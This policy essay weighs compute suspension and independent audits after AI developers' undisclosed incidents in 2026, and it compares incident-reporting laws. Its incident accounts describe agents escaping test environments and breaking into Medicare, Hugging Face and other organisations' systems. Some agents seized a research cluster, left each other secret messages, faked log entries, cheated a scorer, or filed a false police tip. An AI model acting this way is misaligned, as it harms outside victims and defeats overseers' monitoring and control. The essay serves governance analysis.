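# Independent audits and compute suspension after an AI developer's undisclosed incident

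## The 2026 incidents and the remedy they raised

When an AI developer has a serious accident and the authorities learn of it late, one possible response is to order the company to stop training new models until outside examiners report on what went wrong. This became a practical question in 2026, after a run of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one of them, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running programs. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

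Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The company emailed its notice at 2.42 am Canberra time to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

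Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he complained of the late notice and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relayed OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had known about the breach for at least 29 of the 84 days that passed before it emailed the victim.

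### The other incidents

OpenAI says it found the Medicare breach while reviewing past activity after a worse breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 8 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI system without naming an owner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began its own investigation after an alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

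One day from knowledge to disclosure is fast, but the interval depends on whose knowledge is counted. Staff at a large company can know a fact for weeks before anyone with the authority to report it understands it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

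Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude, instructed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment, broke into the systems of three real organisations. The first break-in was in April. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied it. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

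That search had missed a set of records. In August Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, which it disclosed in September along with a longer analysis. In that analysis it also retracted part of its July account, which had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure, largely because Claude had kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that Claude had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The first report, which Anthropic had volunteered, therefore gave too mild a picture of the breaches.

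Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular says it alerted the relevant AI companies in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It argued that they did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google also says it contacted the companies concerned, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. Neither Anews nor Hindustan Times says when Google did so. The dates would help show whether this was an undisclosed incident, meaning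 one that the developer did not report to the authority or the victim by the time it was due, or for a long time after learning of it. If Google told both promptly, it withheld the breaches only from the public.

In the last case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October that one of its test agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that officials had processed none of them and that the department's systems were intact. Accounts differ on the year, but more reports support 2026. MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, dates all 20 applications to between May and August 2026, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives the same year.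 PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025.

Anthropic's public report of 9 October also described an incident on 18 July, when a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website that collects such tips for the Philadelphia police. A spam filter stopped it before any detective read it. According to a police statement relayed by PJ Media, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

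| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or authority heard from the developer | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July for two; later for the third | 30 July |
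| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | By September | September |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August (year of the August batch in dispute) | Probably during a record search that began in July | 8 October | 9 October |

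In most rows, the longest gap comes before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic's January breach went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. Once the company had looked and found the first three incidents, it took only three days to start contacting the victims. A penalty for late reporting does not shorten the delay before discovery unless it also gives developers a reason to look for incidents.

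Hugging Face detected its intruders, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached did not. For now, a regulator will usually learn of an incident from the company that caused it. That is a good argument for giving an outsider access to the records, and also a reason to set the punishment carefully. Anthropic found its breaches because it chose to search, and a company that expects to be shut down if it reports an incident may search less thoroughly.

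### What a halt would act on

In all of these incidents, the models were running in a developer's own training or tests, some of them on a contractor's systems. No customer was using a product, so an order that only pulled products from the market would not have covered any of them. What a useful order would have to cover depends on how developers make and keep their models.

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. In May and June OpenAI started training runs for several research models that it did not intend to release, and one of those models later drove most of the Hugging Face attack. The runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted towards whatever earned a high score, so the model is already acting while it trains. OpenAI traced the first sign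 of trouble, an agent leaving an unauthorised message for other agents, to a training run on 12 May, two months before the attack.

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint after an interruption, so a halt doesn't have to destroy the work already done. But a checkpoint is also a working model that someone can run while training is paused. Anthropic's January breach involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

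From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a large group of linked computers used to train and test unreleased models. An investigator arriving that week would have had to ask whether OpenAI still controlled the machines that held the evidence.

Internal use means running a model inside the company, including before its release. The model behind the Hugging Face attack existed only for internal use. In an update to its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. An order that covered only training would have left those steps to OpenAI's discretion.

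### A halt and an audit

Under the remedy, a regulator orders the developer to stop specified AI work on specified computers, and the results of an outside audit determine when the halt ends. In the Medicare case, that might have meant an order in September to stop running and training the class of agents involved. Auditors whom OpenAI could not dismiss, and whose pay did not depend on their findings, would then have examined what the agents had done and whether the company could now catch such behaviour within days rather than months. The regulator would have lifted the order once their report showed that OpenAI had met the conditions set at the start.

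A compute suspension and an independent audit are each weaker alone. Without an audit, the suspension ends on an arbitrary date or when the company declares itself satisfied. An audit alone leaves the suspect system running while it is examined, and the company loses nothing by handing over documents slowly. Combining the two gives the developer a strong financial motive to let the auditors in. It also gives the auditors a great deal of power over a very expensive asset, and much of the disagreement about the remedy is about that power.

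A fine is one of three more familiar sanctions that work differently from compute suspension. It takes money for something already done, and the developer can pay it while keeping every cluster running. A developer that expects a large return from its next model may treat the fine as a cost of business.

A recall withdraws a released model from its users. Something close to a recall happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching them off for all customers, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News. An order like that takes a product away from customers, but the developer can still train its successor.

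In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of "superintelligent AI", with Representative Greg Casar of Texas as its sponsor in the House. Such a ban sets no conditions for lifting it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Although temporary, this pause differs from a compute suspension imposed on one developer after an undisclosed incident. It would apply to developers with clean records too, and it would end when the rules existed, whatever an auditor had found at any one company.

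### The demand to keep OpenAI's pause

In late September, OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to decide when its own safeguards were good enough.

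Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, objected to that arrangement in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked Altman to keep the pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight is in place. They also asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

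The lawmakers argued in part that OpenAI's managers had disregarded good advice. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. These claims are second-hand and come from critics, but if accurate, they count against leaving the restart to the same managers.

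The letter's other subject was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had been in contact with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information; they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. The dispute also matters for audits, because outside examiners depend on employees who feel able to talk to them. OpenAI had itself brought in Redwood and METR, which evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach.

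The letter is an incomplete version of the remedy. It has no legal force, because a group of representatives can ask a company to maintain a pause but cannot order it to. Its condition that independent oversight exist is also looser than requiring an auditor's report on a particular incident, because a new oversight body could satisfy it without examining the Hugging Face incident. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had asked for something closer to an audit when he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. According to ABC News, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation of the company the same day.

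The executive branch has so far concentrated on reporting. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created five days earlier, told AI companies that they must disclose and repair incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, tied the demand to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents. It has until the start of February 2027, 120 days from its creation, to send the president its recommendations. In Australia the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reported on 1 December that the breach had strengthened the Labor government's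 case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

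## What makes an incident undisclosed

Most of the 2026 incidents seem to have fallen outside the reporting laws in force at the time, so a developer could often stay silent without breaking any rule. A developer can also break a rule fairly innocently, by missing a deadline because it did not realise the reporting period had begun. Whether a halt is a sensible response depends on what the developer knew, when it knew it, and what it had to report.

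### Ignorance, delay, omission and concealment

A developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. Anthropic learned that its models had hacked three outside organisations only when it searched its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). A fine for late reporting is little use in such a case. It is more useful for the regulator to check whether the company can now detect the same behaviour quickly, and suspending its compute makes sense until it can.

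Delay is different because the developer has the facts but withholds them for a while. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and said it had wanted to finish investigating. That reason has some merit, since early accounts of an incident are often wrong. But a victim with an open security flaw needs a prompt warning more than a complete account. Regulators can deal with most delay by accepting a short first notice that the developer corrects later, and by raising the fine for each day the developer waits. Suspending a company's training for reporting late is hard to justify unless the delay raises doubt about whether the danger has passed.

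An omission can do more damage than a delay, because a recipient who believes the report may stop asking questions. The omission must be material, meaning that the missing fact would have changed what the recipient did. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic's July account of its breaches was too mild, but the company attributed this to its own faulty analysis and corrected it. House Democrats have complained that OpenAI left two employees' warnings out of its August reply to Congress, which would be an omission if true. An audit remedies omissions by providing access to the underlying records.

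Concealment means that the developer knows about an incident and acts to stop others from finding out, for instance by deleting logs or giving a false answer. The case for combining a compute suspension with an audit is strongest here, because a regulator that has caught a company hiding an incident cannot rely on the company's word about anything else, including whether the model responsible is switched off.

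No public evidence establishes concealment in any of the 2026 incidents, but outsiders cannot yet classify some of them. The San Francisco news site Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Whether the lack of disclosure was ignorance, delay or concealment depends on when OpenAI learned that the agents had hijacked the site.

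### When a developer does not look

Ignorance is the most comfortable of these positions for a company, which can remain ignorant by monitoring poorly, for example by keeping no logs or keeping logs that nobody reads. In the extreme case, managers suspect a problem and avoid checking, which is morally hard to distinguish from concealment.

In a follow-up letter, Congressman Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at its contractor Irregular had noticed anomalous activity before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic leaving the test environments. The letter also asked whether the companies had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic had not addressed the question about anomalous activity when Casar first asked it in August. If there were no logs, Anthropic did not know about the activity because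 of its own carelessness. If there were logs that nobody read, it already had the evidence. If somebody saw the traffic and understood it, the three days between discovery and notification understate the delay.

OpenAI's case is also unclear because one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May, weeks before its leaders understood the problem. METR and Redwood could not establish who knew what. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined them to an 18-day window, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. They disclosed these limits, but the excluded questions are the ones needed to tell whether OpenAI was unaware of the problem or knew and delayed.

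It seems better for a legislature to impose a separate duty to monitor agents and keep the logs than to start the reporting clock on the day a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Lawyers could argue about that date for years, but an auditor can check compliance with a monitoring and logging duty without reconstructing anyone's state of mind. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, similarly recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent's actions back to its source.

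### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
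- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The last item on the list doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

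Before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed its duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press. The act's whistleblower chapter still has broader wording, which also covers property damage from tampering with a model's weights.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act does not specify whose discovery counts, so it is unclear whether a junior engineer's observation would start the reporting period. The act also does not require the developer to tell the victim, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. A developer could therefore comply in full without the victim or the public learning of the incident.

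SB 53 deals unevenly with the four kinds of silence. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, so correcting an omission is optional. However, the act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It also gives the attorney general an indirect way to act against poor monitoring. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. A company that promised close monitoring and didn't provide it would be in breach even if it never discovered an incident, though this works only to the extent that its promises are specific.

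The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers are liable. SB 53 gives no authority a power to halt anything.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, bringing some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IRMI lists the same required report details for both states. Incidents too small for California's definition are therefore likely, in many cases, to be too small for New York's. Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

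New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips, writing before the March amendment, said the period runs from "determining" that an incident occurred. If the final text keeps that trigger, a cautious company could spend weeks deciding whether it had an incident before the 72 hours began. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, also writing before the amendment, gave the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act contains no express power to stop training.

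Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

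The act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, defines "undue delay" in days. The developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The count starts when the developer knows of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report can be brief. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This answers OpenAI's excuse in the Medicare case better than California's optional amendment does, since the developer can investigate and keep the authorities informed at the same time.

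| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, probably much as in California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred (before the March amendment) | Awareness of the model's involvement |
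| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
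| Power to halt | None | No express power to stop training | Restriction or withdrawal from the market; no express power to stop training |

All three regimes focus on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many of them able to browse the web or control a computer. California encourages but does not require incident reports for models below its computing threshold.

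### The White House statement

In October 2026 there was a federal demand for notification and repair, but no federal law required them. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, reports that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force declared on 9 October that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional" and called it a critical national-security duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes them as saying that "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs would "not be tolerated".

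The task force named no penalty. It also gave no legal basis for its demand, and would have struggled to find one. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal statute or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them.

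Later events confirm that the statement did not create a duty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, was still explaining why it was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported. In November the task force changed its approach, and its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that companies would report more freely, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg.

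Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for candid, early reports. Such protection suits a company that has just discovered its own failure, but extending it to one that hid an incident until a journalist called would reward the conduct that reporting laws are meant to prevent.

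### The Medicare, Hugging Face and visa cases

OpenAI probably violated no AI reporting duty by not disclosing the Medicare portal breach. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and New York's act was not yet in force. The breach killed or injured nobody and fell far below California's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI could conceivably have had a duty to report it in the EU, because the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the victim was outside the EU and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

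These laws did not prohibit OpenAI's silence. The incident was still undisclosed in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI kept it from the victim for 29 days after learning of it. That is nearly twice California's deadline for reporting graver incidents and almost ten times New York's, so it is hard to call the disclosure prompt. But a regulator that wanted to suspend OpenAI's training over the delay could not have cited a broken reporting rule.

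In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim and the public a day after linking its own agents to the attack. California did not think its reporting law applied. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The main obstacle was the amount of harm that SB 53 requires. The common explanation, as given in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, attributes the gap partly to an express exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. That part is wrong, because the act excludes only deception of the developer in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack.

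OpenAI arguably did have to report. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR published its finding that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. California would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a disaster on the scale the act describes. The state has not taken the view that OpenAI had to report. A spokesperson for Snow's office told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

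GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities but does not give the date. If the breach counted as serious under the Code, the five-day deadline expired on 25 July. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI then, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August.

The undisclosed event in the Hugging Face case was the agent's internet access in late May. It caused no known harm, and no law clearly required a report. If it had been reported, an outside reader might have asked for better monitoring six weeks before the attack.

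The visa applications are the mildest of the three cases. None of the reporting laws covers a model that files 20 incomplete forms that officials never process. TVN24 dates Anthropic's discovery of its latest incidents to late September, so the company told the State Department within a few weeks at most, and a day before the Super Intelligence Force issued its demand. Anthropic does deserve criticism for taking about four months to notice the application from May. Philadelphia's police made a similar complaint about the false murder tip. Hoefer recounts that roughly two months passed before they were told it was an error. Both are cases of ignorance, and better monitoring is the remedy.

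### Incidents during internal testing

All three cases arose while a company was training, testing or using a model internally, where it is hardest to say what a developer should report. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If a company had to file a report every time they succeeded, officials would receive more reports than they could review, and the company would have a reason to test less.

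KQED reports that an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model succeeded, then found a way to the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. Reaching the internet was an incident, even though it happened in the same session as the escape, which was the result of the test.

Federal agencies adopted a similar distinction on 16 October, in voluntary guidance for companies that train and evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. Actions that the operator requested or an outside attacker induced do not count, but an incident can qualify without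 harming an outsider. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under these definitions, the visa applications would qualify as a control incident, and OpenAI's observation in May would be at least a near-miss. However, neither the guidance nor OpenAI's own framework for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) is binding. OpenAI published that framework in September along with six more incidents, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*.

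A binding rule would be easiest to apply if it drew the line at the boundary of the developer's own systems. When an agent gets into someone else's computer, the developer should have to tell the owner and an authority within days, because the owner never agreed to take part in a test. The burden would be small, since Anthropic's July search found only about one such case in every 47,000 tests.

That line would miss some of the most worrying events, such as the takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters by the company's own agents in July. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover the takeover. These reports could stay confidential, since there is no outside victim to warn, and would need a severity threshold to keep their number manageable. Under the law in July 2026, as California's officials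 read it, OpenAI probably did not have to disclose the takeover.

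## What an independent audit has to establish

When OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters in July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had regained control. A regulator that had ordered the cluster to stop would have needed someone to inspect it before it could start again. People call this an audit, but they use the word for three quite different examinations.

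In a compliance audit, examiners check whether the company followed its own rules. In an adequacy assessment, they judge the rules themselves, since a company can fully comply with a bad procedure. In an incident investigation, they reconstruct a particular event and determine whether it could happen again.

### Which examination could end a suspension

A compliance audit is the easiest of these to carry out, but it gives the weakest reason for lifting a suspension. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that restrict hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. This is a normal way to measure what a model can do, so an auditor who compared the test with OpenAI's written procedure might have found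 nothing wrong.

An adequacy assessment goes deeper but has no clear stopping point. No settled standard exists for how closely a developer should watch its agents, so a conscientious examiner can always think of another improvement, and a company could wait indefinitely for a verdict that its rules were good enough. Such broad judgements belong in legislation or licensing, where they apply to every developer.

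An incident investigation has a limited subject, which suits a suspension order because the order has to end at some point. But finding the cause of a breach doesn't repair it. The best basis for lifting a suspension is probably an incident investigation followed by an adequacy assessment of the repair alone. In the Medicare case, the auditors would have had to test whatever OpenAI had changed in its monitoring.

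That test should concentrate on detection, because nobody can prove that an agent will never again leave its test environment. Examiners can stage the behaviour and time how long the company takes to notice and stop it. Compliance audits become useful after the restart, to check whether the company has kept the repair in place.

### Who controls the auditor

An auditor can be outside the company and still depend on it. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again. The obvious remedy is for the regulator to choose the auditor, or at least to be able to veto the developer's choice.

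The developer will probably pay for the audit, as banks do when their supervisors appoint a reviewer. This is tolerable if the developer cannot withhold the fee over an unwelcome finding. Some evaluators avoid the conflict of interest by working unpaid.

A developer's control over the audit's scope deserves more suspicion. If the developer chooses the questions, even an honest auditor can write an accurate report that omits what the regulator most needs to know.

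Developers have fair reasons to redact a report, such as protecting trade secrets or hiding an unfixed security flaw. The regulator can accept redactions in the public version as long as it receives the full one. Whether the developer may approve publication is a separate question. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed at the top of its findings that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026). Lawyers can check for confidential material, but it is harder to see why a communications department, which looks after the company's reputation, should approve an evaluation of its product.

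An independent auditor also needs evidence to examine. After an incident like those of 2026, that means at least:

- logs of what the agents did, including network records that the agents could not alter;
- checkpoints from before, during and after the incident, which the auditors can run themselves;
- monitoring records that show which alerts went off, who read them and when;
- staff, including junior staff, whom the auditors choose and can interview without a manager in the room.

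The checkpoints matter because problems may start long before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, made this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. Without the monitoring records, an auditor cannot tell whether a company knew about an incident and kept quiet or didn't know about it.

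METR wants developers to track misbehaviour by their agents systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could run only one of the two models, and the training was outside the agreed scope.

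### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on an investigation limited to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

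Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, went to OpenAI's offices that evening for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in all. They published their findings on 26 August.

The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion, so the company's view of what was relevant shaped the sample. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them already in the earlier set), chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They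 concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

On the third visit they also corrected a misunderstanding. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages meant a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that was organising much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would have missed this in their report.

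Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had been given unintentionally impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot.

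This is a good account of what happened, and part of it is useful for prevention, since a developer can check its tasks before giving them to thousands of agents. It is much less informative about whether the same thing could happen again. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, the extent of the security breach, the planned repairs, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The question of a wider pattern became more pressing in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August investigation could not have confirmed or refuted this allegation.

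The investigators could not check everything they wanted to. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI had sensible reasons for making the model inaccessible, but a suspension order that requires a developer to deactivate a model should also preserve a secure way for auditors to query it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data from the company. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and they saw no sign that this was untrue.

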